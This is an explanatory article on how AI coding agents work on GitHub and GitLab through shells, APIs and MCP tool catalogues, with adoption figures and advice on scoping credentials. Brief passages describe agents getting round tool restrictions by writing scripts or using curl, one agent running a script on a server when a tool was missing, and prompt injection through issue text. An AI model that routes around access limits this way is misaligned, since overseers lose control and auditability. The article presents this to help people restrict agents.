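# How language model agents work on code hosting platforms through APIs, SSH and the command line

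## What an agent needs in order to act on a code hosting platform

A code hosting platform is a web service that stores software projects and lets people discuss, test and publish them in one place. GitHub is the largest, and GitLab is a well-known alternative. Until 2025, people and simple bots did nearly all the work on these platforms, with the bots limited to narrow chores such as updating version numbers. Agents now work there too. An agent is a language model (an AI system that takes in and produces text) run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and continues until the task ends. On GitHub, an agent can read a bug report, edit the code, run the tests and propose the corrected version for review, sometimes with nobody watching until it submits the proposal.

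### The agent loop

A language model by itself cannot open a file or contact a server. The software around it, called the scaffolding, does that for it. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, a large study of agents on GitHub, describe the cycle roughly like this:

1. **Context in.** The scaffolding sends the model the task, any standing instructions, and a description of each tool on offer (its name, purpose and parameters, together known as a tool schema).
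2. **Action out.** The model replies with text. If it needs something done, the reply contains a tool call, a structured request for one operation.
3. **Execution.** The scaffolding finds the tool call in the reply, asks the user for permission if the settings require it, and carries out the operation.
4. **Result back.** The scaffolding adds the reply and the operation's output to the context, and sends the whole thing to the model again.

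Suppose the task is to fix a calendar program that skips 29 February. The model has already seen a list of the project's files. Its next reply contains a tool call for the shell, the program that runs typed commands, with the command `pytest tests/test_dates.py`, which runs the project's date tests. The scaffolding runs the command on a real machine and adds the output to the context. Eleven tests passed and one failed with `expected 2028-02-29, got 2028-03-01`. When the scaffolding queries the model again, the context includes the name of the failing test and the wrong date, so the model's next tool call will probably open the file that computes dates.

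That is one turn, and a real task may take dozens. The context grows with each turn, often to tens of thousands of word fragments, because it is the model's only record of what it has done. The loop ends when the model produces a reply stating that the task is complete, and nothing in the loop itself checks whether that is true.

The agent affects the outside world only in the third step, so what it can do depends on the scaffolding, the machine and the credentials stored there. Users can approve each command themselves or set the scaffolding to accept them all. The agent's tools may be a shell that runs any command, a few fixed operations on the platform's API (the network requests through which programs operate a service), or a catalogue that a service publishes under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for offering tools to models.

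### One small bug fix, made by a person

In the calendar example, Ana maintains the program. Its files are kept in a repository, which is a project folder together with the full history of every change to it. Git, a program older than GitHub and separate from it, records that history. GitHub stores the repository and adds most of the features described below.

A user notices the missing day and opens an issue, a numbered post with a discussion thread beneath it. Ana copies the repository to her laptop and starts a branch, a parallel line of history where she can work without changing the main version. She corrects one line, adds a test for leap years and records both as a commit, which is a saved change with an author, a date and a message describing its purpose. Then she pushes the branch, or sends it to GitHub, over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol websites use, or over SSH, a protocol for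 encrypted login to another machine.

Next Ana opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her branch into the main version. The page shows which lines would change. Opening it starts a workflow, an automated job that she defined months ago in a file in the repository. GitHub assigns the job to a runner, usually a temporary machine, which fetches her branch and runs every test in the project. One fails because her correction broke the week numbers. She fixes that, commits and pushes again, and this time the tests pass. Her colleague Ben reads the changed lines, asks for a clearer variable name and approves. Ana merges the pull request and closes the issue. A week later she publishes a release, a numbered version for the public, and a second workflow uploads it to the registry from which other people's programs install it.

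### Why the platform suits an agent

If the agent loop takes Ana's place, very little of this process has to change. The issue already states the task. The history records what people tried before and, if the commit messages are good, why. Tests return results as text within minutes, which is very important for a system that works by reading results, and Robbes and colleagues single out test runs as highly valuable feedback. Pull requests already provide for review, so a project can have a person check the agent's work before it enters the main version without inventing a new procedure. Runners supply the computing power. GitHub's workflow service ran 45.4 billion jobs in the year to 30 September 2026, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. Releases deliver the result to users.

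An agent can do almost everything on GitHub by typing commands. It uses `git` for branches and commits, and `gh`, GitHub's own command-line program, for issues, pull requests and releases. The agent can therefore work in the same text interface that many programmers prefer, without having to navigate pages designed for human eyes as it would to book a hotel.

GitHub sells a coding agent called Copilot cloud agent. According to GitHub's documentation, a user gives it a task through an issue, a comment or a chat message. The agent edits the code and runs the tests on its own temporary machine, then pushes the result to a branch. It can then open a pull request and revise it when a reviewer comments. Its commits are signed, list the person who started the task as co-author, and link to the session log.

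An agent may lack knowledge it needs, because Ana never wrote down much of what she knows about her program. Robbes and colleagues cite a study by Kumar and colleagues, who watched 19 developers work with the agent Cursor and found that its main handicap was missing knowledge of this kind. Supplying it improved the results. Many projects now keep a file for this purpose, commonly named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the scaffolding adds to the context automatically. Tests are also incomplete, since they check only what somebody thought to test. The calendar program may well have passed all of its tests even before Ana's fix.

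### Reading, changing and executing

Platforms divide permissions finely, but nearly every permission lets an agent read, change or execute something. An agent may be able to read code, issues, logs and sometimes passwords that someone left in a file. Changes include commits, comments, settings and releases. Executing means running programs, either on the agent's own machine or, by triggering a workflow, on a runner.

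Each of these powers does limited damage on its own. An agent that can only read, and has no channel to the outside, may misunderstand what it reads but can't leak it. An agent that can only change files leaves commits that a person can inspect and reverse, because Git keeps the old version. A program running on an isolated machine with nothing of value on it can do little harm beyond wasting computing resources.

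Combining permissions creates further risks. An agent that can read a private repository and comment in a public one can leak confidential code in a single careless summary. Workflow files are stored in the repository like any other files, so anyone who can edit them can decide what a runner does next, with whatever credentials the runner holds. An agent that runs commands and also reads issues is exposed to prompt injection, because strangers write issues and their text can steer the model.

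Being able to run programs also tends to expand an agent's other two powers. A program can usually read any file on its machine that its user account can read, and it can use any token (a secret string that lets its holder act on a service) it finds there. An agent set up to edit one repository may therefore be able to edit twenty if a settings file contains the developer's personal token.

The fix to the calendar program needed all three powers, because the model had to read the failing test, change the line and run the test again. Without execution, it could only suggest code for someone else to try. Designers therefore limit each power instead of removing one. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, for example, can read only the repository it is working in and push to only one branch, never directly to the main version. Workflows that its pull requests would trigger wait until a person with write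 access approves them. The agent can't access the secrets that a project stores for its workflows unless someone adds them to its environment, and by default a firewall restricts the connections it can make.

### How many projects use agents

Researchers cannot directly observe who typed a line of code, so they look for traces of agents. Robbes and colleagues compiled 196 rules for recognising 63 agents. The rules cover files that configure an agent, an agent's name as author or co-author of a commit, branch names that follow an agent's convention, and labels on pull requests. The researchers applied the rules to 128,018 recently active GitHub projects, each with at least 10 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits.

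As of 21 February 2026, 15,467 of the projects had agent files or an entry telling Git to ignore such files. Another 12,951 had agent commits but no files. Together they make up 22.20% of the sample, which is the study's conservative estimate. The high estimate corrects for projects that use agents but are missed by the researchers' commit rules. Among projects with agent files, the rules found agent commits in only 61.03%. If the rules miss projects without files at the same rate, about 12,951 ÷ 0.6103 ≈ 21,220 of those projects use agents, and adoption rises to 28.66%. The researchers call this a very rough approximation, and I agree, because people who hide their files may not behave like people who show them.

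*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rerun in early April already showed higher adoption in the same older projects, at 26.46% to 32.89%. Among 12,794 projects created after 29 August 2025, the range was 71.83% to 76.15%. Part of that gap exists because a great many of the new projects are themselves tools for AI agents.

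Well-known projects are increasingly adding instruction files for coding agents. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 active repositories with at least 1,000 stars on 16 October 2026 and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the top level of 26.3% of them. Among the 89 with the most stars, the share was 59.6%. This count covers only those two file names, so it should be lower than a count that also searches commits.

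Pull requests are a better measure of how much of the work agents do than project counts. aiworld.eu's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) tracked a million repositories that the Open Source Security Foundation rates as critical, and reported that pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. The newest figures come from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's yearly report on its own activity data, published on 28 October. They cover the whole platform, generally including private repositories. More than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026). These came to 110 million, about six times the March number. GitHub said that better models, better agent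 tools and more execution in the cloud all arrived around June, but it did not credit any one of them. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* reported that GitHub also added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage during the year to keep up with the load.

### What the counts miss

In these figures, missed cases of agent work are far more common than false alarms. When Robbes and colleagues checked some 1,200 flagged files, commits and pull requests by hand, about 1% or less were clear false alarms. Agent work can be missed because users can switch off an agent's co-author line, and some developers let the agent write the code and then make the commit themselves. Zarzycki also found that, among projects whose agent instructions include rules for commit messages, 7.5% forbid crediting the AI, about twice as many as require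 it.

How much agent activity a study finds depends on which traces it looks for. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories for commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Searching for the agent's own account as author found 28,154 commits, or 3.3% of the 850,157 found when the search also included the signatures it leaves in commit messages. The paper also compared these commits with an independent collection of pull requests and found nearly separate populations. OpenAI's Codex was the largest agent by pull requests but almost absent from commits, and Claude Code was the reverse. A ranking of agents based on only one kind of trace is therefore unreliable.

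GitHub describes its 40% as a floor because it covers only agents GitHub can detect, and its figures suggest that the true share may be much higher. If 110 million was six times the March number, and agents had a 17% share in March, then roughly 90 million pull requests that month showed no sign of an agent. By September, that number had grown to as much as 165 million. New users and ordinary bots could account for some of the growth, but undetected agents are the more obvious explanation. In a Mastodon post, hrbrmstr (2026) quoted an analysis that sorted pull requests into eight groups by vocabulary. One group first appeared in 2026, used words familiar to people who work with coding agents, and by July made up 45% of the pull requests that GitHub attributes to humans. This is suggestive at best, since a person can write the code and let a model write the description.

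The counts can also overstate agents' work. A configuration file shows only that somebody once set up an agent. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude commits in only 63.6% of the projects that had Claude's configuration files, though hidden use would explain part of the gap. GitHub's percentage covers pull requests that an agent first drafted, including those that a person then completely rewrote and those that the project rejected.

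## Choosing between shell commands, direct API calls and tool catalogues

After an agent fixes the leap-year bug in Ana's calendar program, it has to open a pull request. It can run a `gh` command, send an HTTP request to GitHub's API, or call a tool from a catalogue that a server publishes under the Model Context Protocol (MCP). All three produce the same pull request, because `gh` and GitHub's MCP server also send requests to the API. The three methods differ in how much text the model has to read and in what else the agent could do with the same access.

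### One pull request in three forms

The `gh` form is one line of shell:

```
gh pr create --title "Fix leap-year dates" --body "Closes #41" --base main
```

The HTTP form has a method, a path and a body in JSON, a text format for structured data:

```
POST /repos/ana/calendar/pulls
{"title": "Fix leap-year dates", "body": "Closes #41",
 "head": "leap-year", "base": "main"}
```

The MCP form is also JSON, but it names a tool instead of a path:

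```
{"name": "create_pull_request",
 "arguments": {"owner": "ana", "repo": "calendar",
   "title": "Fix leap-year dates", "body": "Closes #41",
   "head": "leap-year", "base": "main"}}
```

An MCP server is a program that connects the scaffolding to a service such as GitHub. At the start of a session, the scaffolding gets a schema for each of the server's tools and forwards the schemas to the model. When the model replies with a call like the one above, the scaffolding passes it to the server, which makes the real request to GitHub and returns the result. Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024. Scaffolding that supports it can use any MCP server without custom code.

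The model has to know that an operation exists and how to write it. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) identifies the source of this knowledge as the main difference between MCP and the command line. For `gh`, the model learned it in training from many manuals, tutorials and scripts, and can run `gh pr create --help` if it can't recall an option. For an HTTP request, the model also relies on its training, or on documentation that the agent looks up. With MCP, the request sent to the model includes the knowledge as a schema.

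Access to documentation adds little when an agent works on a well-known platform. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave agents 192 tasks on GitLab. Working from a terminal, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 76.5% of them without documentation and 79.1% with it, a difference smaller than the standard error. The cost per task rose from $0.28 without documentation to $0.48 with it.

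The three interfaces also report errors differently. Suppose the agent forgot to commit, so its branch contains nothing new. `gh` prints a one-sentence explanation and exits with a nonzero code, which signals failure in the shell. The API returns status 422 and a JSON message. The MCP server returns a result marked as an error, normally with GitHub's message inside. In *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents*, Malik, Talasu and colleagues (2026) estimate that recovering from an error takes 300 to 1,200 tokens on the command line and 100 to 300 with MCP, but they give no measurements to support these figures. In an analysis of a terminal agent on ServiceNow, a business platform, Bechard and colleagues found similar error rates in successful and failed tasks, which suggests that the agent usually recovers from a rejected call. Errors that look like success are harder to handle. One ServiceNow request to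 act as another user returned status 200 ("OK") but had no effect, because the feature depended on browser cookies.

A shell is hard to restrict. A rule that allows `gh pr create` and blocks every other `gh` command achieves little if the agent can also run `curl`, a general program for web requests. Without `curl`, the agent can write a short script to send the same requests. With an HTTP tool, a filter can check each request's method and path, allowing new pull requests and refusing deletions. An MCP catalogue can omit an operation. In all three cases, GitHub rejects anything that the token does not permit.

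### The same GitHub task in seven scaffoldings

Critics usually object that MCP is expensive, because most scaffoldings resend the whole tool catalogue every turn. Practitioners have reported that it costs 3 to 35 times as much as the command line, but without enough detail for anyone to repeat their measurements. Alier Forment and colleagues built a controlled test to settle the question. The test left it unresolved but revealed a larger effect that they had not designed it to find.

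The agents had six operations to perform on a private GitHub repository: find a particular issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request, and report how many files a directory contains. After each run, a script queried GitHub for the branch, the patched file and the pull request, and checked the reported file count, rather than relying on the agent's claim of success. The script restored the repository before every run.

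The researchers tested five models: two from OpenAI, one from Anthropic, and two open-weight models (which anyone can download) that ran on the researchers' own hardware. Five of the seven scaffoldings support MCP. The researchers ran those five both with GitHub's official MCP server, which offers 44 tools, and with only a shell and `gh`. The other two, pi and Tau, used only the command line. The agents completed the task in 40 of 46 runs.

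| Scaffolding | Median input tokens, command line | Median input tokens, MCP | Completed runs (command line / MCP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 14,660 | no support | 4 / – |
| Tau | 16,459 | no support | 4 / – |
| Codex | 82,378 | 1,325,312 | 4 / 2 |
| Hermes | 83,954 | 70,836 | 3 / 4 |
| opencode | 137,800 | 130,382 | 3 / 4 |
| qwen-code | 297,649 | 219,075 | 4 / 3 |
| Claude Code | 410,797 | 235,892 | 2 / 3 |

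On the command line, with no MCP server attached, the five scaffoldings that support MCP used 5 to 28 times as many tokens as the two that don't. The mix of models differs between scaffoldings, and the figure for Claude Code is based on two runs, but the gap remains when the model is the same. GLM-5.2, the larger open-weight model, used 13,588 tokens in pi and about 24 times as many in qwen-code (322,868).

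Part of the reason is how much each scaffolding sends before any work begins. Claude Code's requests started at around 22,000 tokens, including descriptions of 27 built-in tools. The median pi run used fewer tokens than that for the whole job. Tau, an independent program with the same minimal design, came within 12% of pi's total, so the design is a better explanation than any quirk of pi's code. Missing MCP support is probably just a common feature of small scaffoldings, not the reason they use fewer tokens. However, pi and Tau also differ from the others in ways the study did not measure.

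The comparison between MCP and the command line was inconclusive. In thirteen cases, the same scaffolding and model completed the task both ways. MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. Nine of the thirteen ratios lay between 0.61 and 1.30. When the researchers repeated the configurations that used local models, the highest token count among identical runs was typically 1.5 times the lowest, so they treat any difference below about twofold as noise. The ratio of 29 came from a model with 27 billion parameters, small by current standards, which made 108 tool calls in Codex with MCP before it finished. In Tau, the same model completed the task with 17,416 tokens, 1/139 of what it used in Codex with MCP.

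MCP and the command line each failed in 3 of 19 runs, and each completed 25 of 29 runs in the repetitions. The MCP failures were in expensive configurations and cost $0.41 at list prices, against $0.06 for the command-line failures. Failed runs therefore accounted for 12.9% of spending on MCP and 2.2% on the command line. With only three failures each, this difference could easily be luck. Without the smallest model, MCP failed three times in 14 and the command line once, but the researchers chose that split after seeing the results. One failure does look systematic, because GLM-5.2 in qwen-code failed all four attempts with MCP but succeeded from the command line.

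The wasted share would have exceeded 40%, rather than 12.9%, if the researchers had scored one misconfigured run as a failure. In one scaffolding's configuration file, they had written the MCP server's credential as a variable in a form that the scaffolding did not expand. The server started with the variable's name in place of its value, and GitHub rejected every call. The run looked like an ordinary partial failure, with the catalogue attached, MCP tools in use, a normal cost and no recorded error. Only the agent's closing message mentioned the unexpanded variable. The researchers corrected the credential and ran the configuration three more times, and the agent completed the task each time.

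An agent given an interface may not use it. In 21 earlier runs on a public repository with the MCP server attached, six used only MCP tools and six used only the shell. Telling the agent which interface to use made little difference. Removing the shell's credentials worked better, but even then only 11 of 17 logged MCP runs used only MCP tools. A benchmark that doesn't check which tools the agent called may be measuring a mixture of interfaces.

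These results all come from one task on a platform with a mature command-line program. MCP would probably compare better on a service without such a program. The researchers also ran most of the hosted configurations only once.

### The price of resending a catalogue

If a catalogue takes up S tokens and a task needs N requests, the scaffolding sends S × N tokens of tool descriptions in total. Malik and colleagues put a GitHub server at 80 tools of about 700 tokens each, or about 55,000 tokens. Over 20 requests, that would be 1.1 million tokens, about 75 times what pi used for the entire task.

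That size is an estimate, and a calculation from the run logs of Alier Forment and colleagues gives a much smaller one. In opencode, GLM-5.2 used 73,486 tokens and 11 tool calls from the command line, with 10 schemas in each request. With MCP it used 131,649 tokens and 9 calls, with 57 schemas in each request. If each call took one request and the closing reply took another, requests averaged about 6,100 tokens from the command line and 13,200 with MCP. The 47 extra schemas would then account for about 7,000 tokens, or 150 each. The same calculation for Claude Code gives about 6,100 tokens, or 130 each. This method is rough because the command outputs in the context also differ in length, but both results are near 6,500 tokens for the catalogue. At that size, twenty requests would include 130,000 tokens of tool descriptions.

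Even with that overhead, MCP used no more tokens than the command line in the median pair, partly because it took fewer turns. With OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, opencode made 17 tool calls from the command line and 9 with MCP, and the totals were almost equal at 137,800 and 129,114 tokens. Each turn avoided saves resending the catalogue and the rest of the context. A model that keeps repeating steps without making progress, as the small one did in Codex, uses more tokens because every extra turn resends the catalogue.

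Caching reduces the bill further. Model providers store the beginning of a request and charge less when the next request starts with the same text, and a catalogue doesn't change between requests. At a 90% discount, twenty copies of a 6,500-token catalogue cost as much as 6,500 + 19 × 650 = 18,850 ordinary tokens. Over all completed runs in the five scaffoldings that support MCP, the median MCP run cost 12% more than the median command-line run at list prices and 20% more with cached input discounted. These medians cover different mixes of models, so both percentages are weak evidence of how MCP itself affects cost. Even when cached, the tool descriptions still fill part of the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once.

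A scaffolding can avoid most of the problem by fetching descriptions on demand. It gives the model two small tools, one that looks up a tool's schema by name and one that runs the tool. Malik and colleagues estimate that this pair takes 170 tokens. Using two tools from the 80-tool server would then take 170 + 2 × 700 = 1,570 tokens of description instead of 55,000. Hermes works this way and sent 7 schemas per request. Its four completed MCP runs used a median of 70,836 tokens. The twelve completed runs in scaffoldings that sent all 44 GitHub schemas with every request used a median of 216,986, or 3.1 times as many. No other scaffolding in the study fetched descriptions on demand, so other features of Hermes could explain the difference. The researchers call on-demand fetching a mechanism worth testing.

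### Identical operations, different behaviour

An MCP server and a command-line program rarely offer exactly the same operations, which makes them hard to compare. Shi, Pang and Li (2026) removed that difference in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* by writing one list of permitted operations for each test environment and generating both an MCP version and a command-line version from it. The same software checked and executed the model's actions in both versions.

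The form still mattered, but which one worked better varied by task and model. Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, succeeded on 56.7% of simulated household tasks with commands but only 20.1% with MCP. In a simulated web shop, it scored 59.5 with commands and 64.4 with MCP. MCP used 54,900 more tokens per household task but 35,000 fewer per shopping task. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with MCP on the household tasks, succeeding on 67.2% compared with 56.7% with commands. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the strongest of the six models overall, scores with commands and MCP never differed by more than 3.8 points.

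The researchers also paired 2,004 episodes that started from identical conditions. In 94.3% of them the agent's behaviour diverged, usually near the beginning, most often because the model chose a different action and less often because of formatting errors.

The environments in this study were households, a shop and school science experiments rather than code repositories, and the commands came from a list written for the study. The main argument for using the command line on GitHub is that models have seen millions of `git` commands in training, but that gave them no advantage here. The study is good evidence that presentation alone can change results, especially for weaker models, but it doesn't show which form to use for pull requests.

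### From special interfaces to a bare shell

The idea that agents need their own interfaces goes back to 2024, when *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) argued that the Linux shell suits people better than models. Its agent had commands for searching, viewing a file 100 lines at a time, and replacing a range of lines. The editing command ran a syntax checker and discarded any edit that introduced a syntax error. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues tested the agent on 300 bug fixes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues that checks each fix by running existing tests.

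GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of the issues with the special interface. With only a shell, it solved 11.0% when the prompt included a worked demonstration and 7.3% when it didn't. The often-quoted gain of 10.7 points is measured against the shell without a demonstration, so the 7-point gain over the shell with one is the fairer comparison.

The researchers then changed one part at a time. Success fell to 10.3% without the editing command and to 15.0% when the command lacked its syntax checker. It was 12.7% when the interface showed whole files and 14.3% when it showed only 30 lines. An interface that displayed search matches one by one, as a human's editor does, scored 12.0%, lower than the 15.7% with no search commands. The model kept requesting the next match until it had gone through all of them, which used up its budget.

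Models have since improved enough to need much less help from the interface. The same team later released mini-swe-agent, whose only tool is bash, a common shell, and reported that it solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues checked by people. The team says that much of the special interface work of 2024 is no longer necessary for a useful agent. SWE-bench now runs all language models in this bare setup when it compares them. The 11% and 74% results come from different models and issues, so they can't isolate the effect of the interface, but they do show that a shell is no longer much of an obstacle.

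Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, examined how interface design still affects newer models. They ran three models on 65 repository issues, ten times each, with six sets of tools that could all do roughly the same things. Success rates were similar across the tool sets, but consistency varied. With the shell alone, Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest model, had a 2.0% chance of solving an issue in nine out of nine attempts. Adding simple tools for searching, viewing and editing raised that to 9.4%. The same addition raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's chance from 25.2% to 28.3%. The tools seem to help by preventing malformed commands and broken edits, which weak models produce more often. They made the two stronger models less efficient, because those models split up work they would otherwise have combined in one shell command.

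In one of the six setups, the model wrote blocks of Python instead of calling tools, so a single step could search every file, change the matches and run a check. This took up to 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens than the shell, with similar success rates. The weakest model was less consistent, however, and its nine-out-of-nine rate fell to 0.2%. Anthropic has described the same approach for MCP, in which the model writes a program that calls the tools. The savings should be greatest for repetitive jobs such as labelling forty issues, which a program can do in one short loop instead of forty separate tool calls.

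### Missing tools and missing fields

MCP did much worse in Bechard and colleagues' GitLab experiment than in the GitHub one. Their MCP agents used a popular open-source server with 81 tools. The researchers also tested a terminal, a web browser, and a single general tool that can send any request to GitLab's API.

| Interface to GitLab | Sonnet 4.6: success | Sonnet 4.6: cost per task | Opus 4.6: success | Opus 4.6: cost per task |
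|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP catalogue | 45.2% | $0.48 | 46.8% | $0.90 |
| Terminal | 76.5% | $0.28 | 80.2% | $0.50 |
| Single API tool | 80.8% | $0.17 | 80.3% | $0.31 |
| Web browser | 82.9% | $0.88 | 81.9% | $0.85 |

The catalogue had no tool for starring a project or adding a member to one, and its default settings left out the tools for milestones. Even on the 127 tasks the catalogue covered, Sonnet 4.6 scored 66.9% with MCP and 80.2% from the terminal. The researchers attribute this remaining gap to narrow tools. If a tool for creating an issue accepts five fields and the task requires a sixth, the agent cannot complete the task.

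The single API tool did about as well as the terminal, so the shell does not explain the difference. Neither does the protocol, since a server could publish that one general tool over MCP. In the GitHub experiment, the catalogue covered all the work on the platform, and agents using MCP completed the task as often as agents using the command line. It therefore makes sense to check, before adopting a server, whether its tools and the fields they accept cover the job. The GitLab tasks were short, mostly needing a handful of API calls. Longer jobs would make more use of a terminal's extra capabilities, such as saving large results to a file and filtering them there.

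### The access-control case for MCP

Malik and colleagues at Microsoft defend MCP on other grounds. An agent with a shell can use any credential it finds on its machine, whereas an MCP server can hold the credential without exposing it to the model. The server offers only the operations its operator has declared, can apply different permissions to different users, and can log who called which tool and with what result. Fifty developers could share one server, each with their own permissions, but shell access would require a separate container or virtual machine for each developer.

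Malik and colleagues have no experiment to support this argument, and they compare an unrestricted shell with a properly configured MCP server, which favours MCP from the start. Bechard and colleagues reply that control should be applied through the credential, because an account with a narrow role limits what any command can do. The agent can also run in a container that can reach only the platform, through a proxy that holds the token, adds it to outgoing requests and logs them. That would give a shell much of what Malik and colleagues want from MCP. This proposal is also untested, and in Bechard and colleagues' own experiments the agent could read the authentication headers.

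They concede that typed tools have advantages in permissions and auditing, but only when the catalogue includes the tools a task needs. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, their MCP agent had no tool for the data it needed, so it used its other tools to create and run a script on the server, which is harder to audit than an ordinary request.

A catalogue also doesn't restrict an agent that can take the same actions another way. Most coding agents have a shell, and Alier Forment's runs show that they use it readily. If the shell has a token that can merge, leaving the merge tool out of an MCP server won't stop the agent from merging. The server is also one more program to trust, with its own network connection, and its tool descriptions are added directly to the model's context.

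### A rule for choosing

An agent that changes code already needs a shell to run the tests. For Ana's bug fix, `git`, `gh` and a token limited to the one repository are enough, without a tool catalogue. This is a sensible default for most work on GitHub or GitLab with a capable model. A weaker model should also get simple tools for viewing and editing files.

An agent that never runs code, such as one that only labels new issues, shouldn't have a shell. It works well with a single API tool behind a filter that holds the token and accepts only the methods and paths the agent needs.

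An MCP catalogue is worth its overhead in these cases:

- The service has no good command-line program.
- People with different permissions share the agent.
- Someone needs a log of each operation by name.

Whoever sets up a tool catalogue should enable only the tools the job requires, or use scaffolding that fetches tool descriptions on demand. They should also remove the shell's credentials for the same service and make one test call to confirm that the catalogue's server can log in.

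To save money, it makes sense to try smaller scaffolding before changing the interface. Testing either change requires running a real task several times, checking the repository afterwards, and looking at which tools the agent called.

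## Giving the agent credentials: tokens, SSH keys and app identities

GitHub allows or refuses each request based on its credential, usually a token or an SSH key, regardless of which interface an agent uses or whether a person or a program sent the request. What an agent can do on the platform therefore depends mostly on which credentials it can find.

### What an agent inherits by default

Suppose Ana starts a coding agent from a terminal on her laptop. The agent runs under her user account instead of getting its own. As Heaton (2026) writes in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, "It runs as you." The agent can therefore use her `gh` login, the SSH keys in her home directory and any tokens she has left in settings files.

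The `gh` login alone gives the agent broad access. GitHub's manual page *gh auth login* explains that after a user such as Ana logs in through her browser, `gh` saves a token in the system's credential store, or in a plain text file if it finds no working store. The store doesn't keep the token from the agent, because any `gh` command the agent runs will fetch it. The token has at least three scopes (broad categories of permission), `repo`, `read:org` and `gist`, and GitHub's *gh auth refresh* states that users cannot remove them. The `repo` scope allows reading and writing in every repository Ana can use.

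Ana can give the agent a narrower token through an environment variable, `GH_TOKEN`. ManKier's *gh-auth-login*, a copy of the June 2026 manual, recommends this method for fine-grained tokens. But her own login is still on the laptop, and `gh` uses it in any shell where the variable is missing. If the repository has an SSH address, `git push` uses Ana's SSH key instead of the token. To make the narrow token the only credential available, she has to run the agent under a separate user account or on another machine.

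### The alternatives compared

The table shows the credentials an agent is most likely to use, based on GitHub's reference page for credential types. GitLab has similar ones under other names.

| Credential | What it opens | How long it lasts | Actor | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token from a `gh` browser login | All the user's repositories, within broad scopes | No fixed end | The user | The user withdraws the app's authorisation |
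| Classic personal token | All the user's repositories, within broad scopes | No fixed end unless the user sets one | The user | The user deletes it |
| Fine-grained personal token | Chosen repositories of one owner, with chosen permissions | Up to a year, or no end date | The user | The user or the organisation's owner revokes it |
| App installation token | Repositories and permissions granted to the app, or fewer | 1 hour | The app | The app revokes it early, or the owner uninstalls the app |
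| Workflow token (`GITHUB_TOKEN`) | The repository that contains the workflow | Until the job ends | The workflow run | No manual method |
| Deploy key | Git access to one repository, read-only by default | No end date | The repository | A repository administrator deletes it |
| User SSH key | Git access to all the user's repositories | No fixed end | The user | The user deletes it |

GitHub recommends fine-grained personal tokens over classic ones. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, the creator picks the repositories and sets each permission separately, and an organisation can require approval first. All fine-grained tokens can read every public repository, but they can't contribute to public repositories where the user isn't a member, and they don't work for outside collaborators or for GitHub's package registry. An agent that sends fixes to strangers' open source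 projects may therefore need a classic token. Limiting that token to the `public_repo` scope keeps the agent out of private code.

A GitHub App is an identity for software rather than for a person. It has no password and takes up no paid seat. GitHub's *Managing deploy keys* describes the setup, which in Ana's case would go like this:

1. She registers an app and chooses the most it may ever do.
2. She downloads the app's private key, which the app uses to prove its identity.
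3. She installs the app on the `calendar` repository.
4. When the agent has a job to do, a small program signs a request with the private key and asks GitHub for an installation token.
5. GitHub returns a token that works for one hour.

The request in the fourth step can limit the token to fewer repositories or permissions than the app has, but GitHub won't grant more. The agent needs only the resulting token. The private key can be used to create new tokens indefinitely, so it belongs on a machine the agent can't access. A proxy could hide even the one-hour token from the agent.

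The workflow token is also an installation token, which GitHub creates automatically at the start of each job. It lasts for at most 6 hours on GitHub's own runners and 24 hours on a project's own machines. To prevent endless loops, GitHub does not start new workflows in response to most events that this token causes. So when an agent pushes code with it, the push doesn't start the project's tests. Projects can get around this with an app token or a personal token, but Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* warns that this makes loops possible again.

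Personal tokens also make the agent's work look like Ana's. If the agent closes an issue with her token, the timeline shows her name. With an installation token, it shows the app's name, so Ben can see that software closed the issue and can search for everything else the app did. The author name in a commit doesn't depend on the token. Git takes it from a settings file, and anyone can change it, which is one reason to sign commits. Instead of an app, some projects create a machine user, a second ordinary GitHub account that only software uses. GitHub allows this if a person sets up the account, but on personal repositories a machine user always gets write access.

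Short lifetimes matter because revocation has gaps. GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* explains that GitHub automatically revokes tokens that appear in a public repository. Anyone who finds a leaked personal token can also revoke it by submitting it to an API that requires no login. Neither measure covers SSH keys, so someone has to notice a leaked key and delete it. A deploy key keeps working after the person who created it leaves the project. In a major incident, owners of some enterprise accounts can cut off all personal tokens and user SSH keys at once, but deploy keys and installation tokens still work.

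If a fine-grained token has permission to add SSH keys to its owner's account, the keys it adds continue to work after an organisation owner revokes the token. Few agents need to manage keys, so this permission should stay off.

### What a triage agent needs

Say Ana wants an agent that reads each new issue in `calendar`, labels it, asks for missing details and closes duplicates. It needs access to that one repository and permission to read and write issues, which covers labels, comments and closing. Permission to read the code is optional, but would let the agent check whether a function named in a bug report exists. If the agent runs in a workflow, Ana can write this in the workflow file:

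```
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: write
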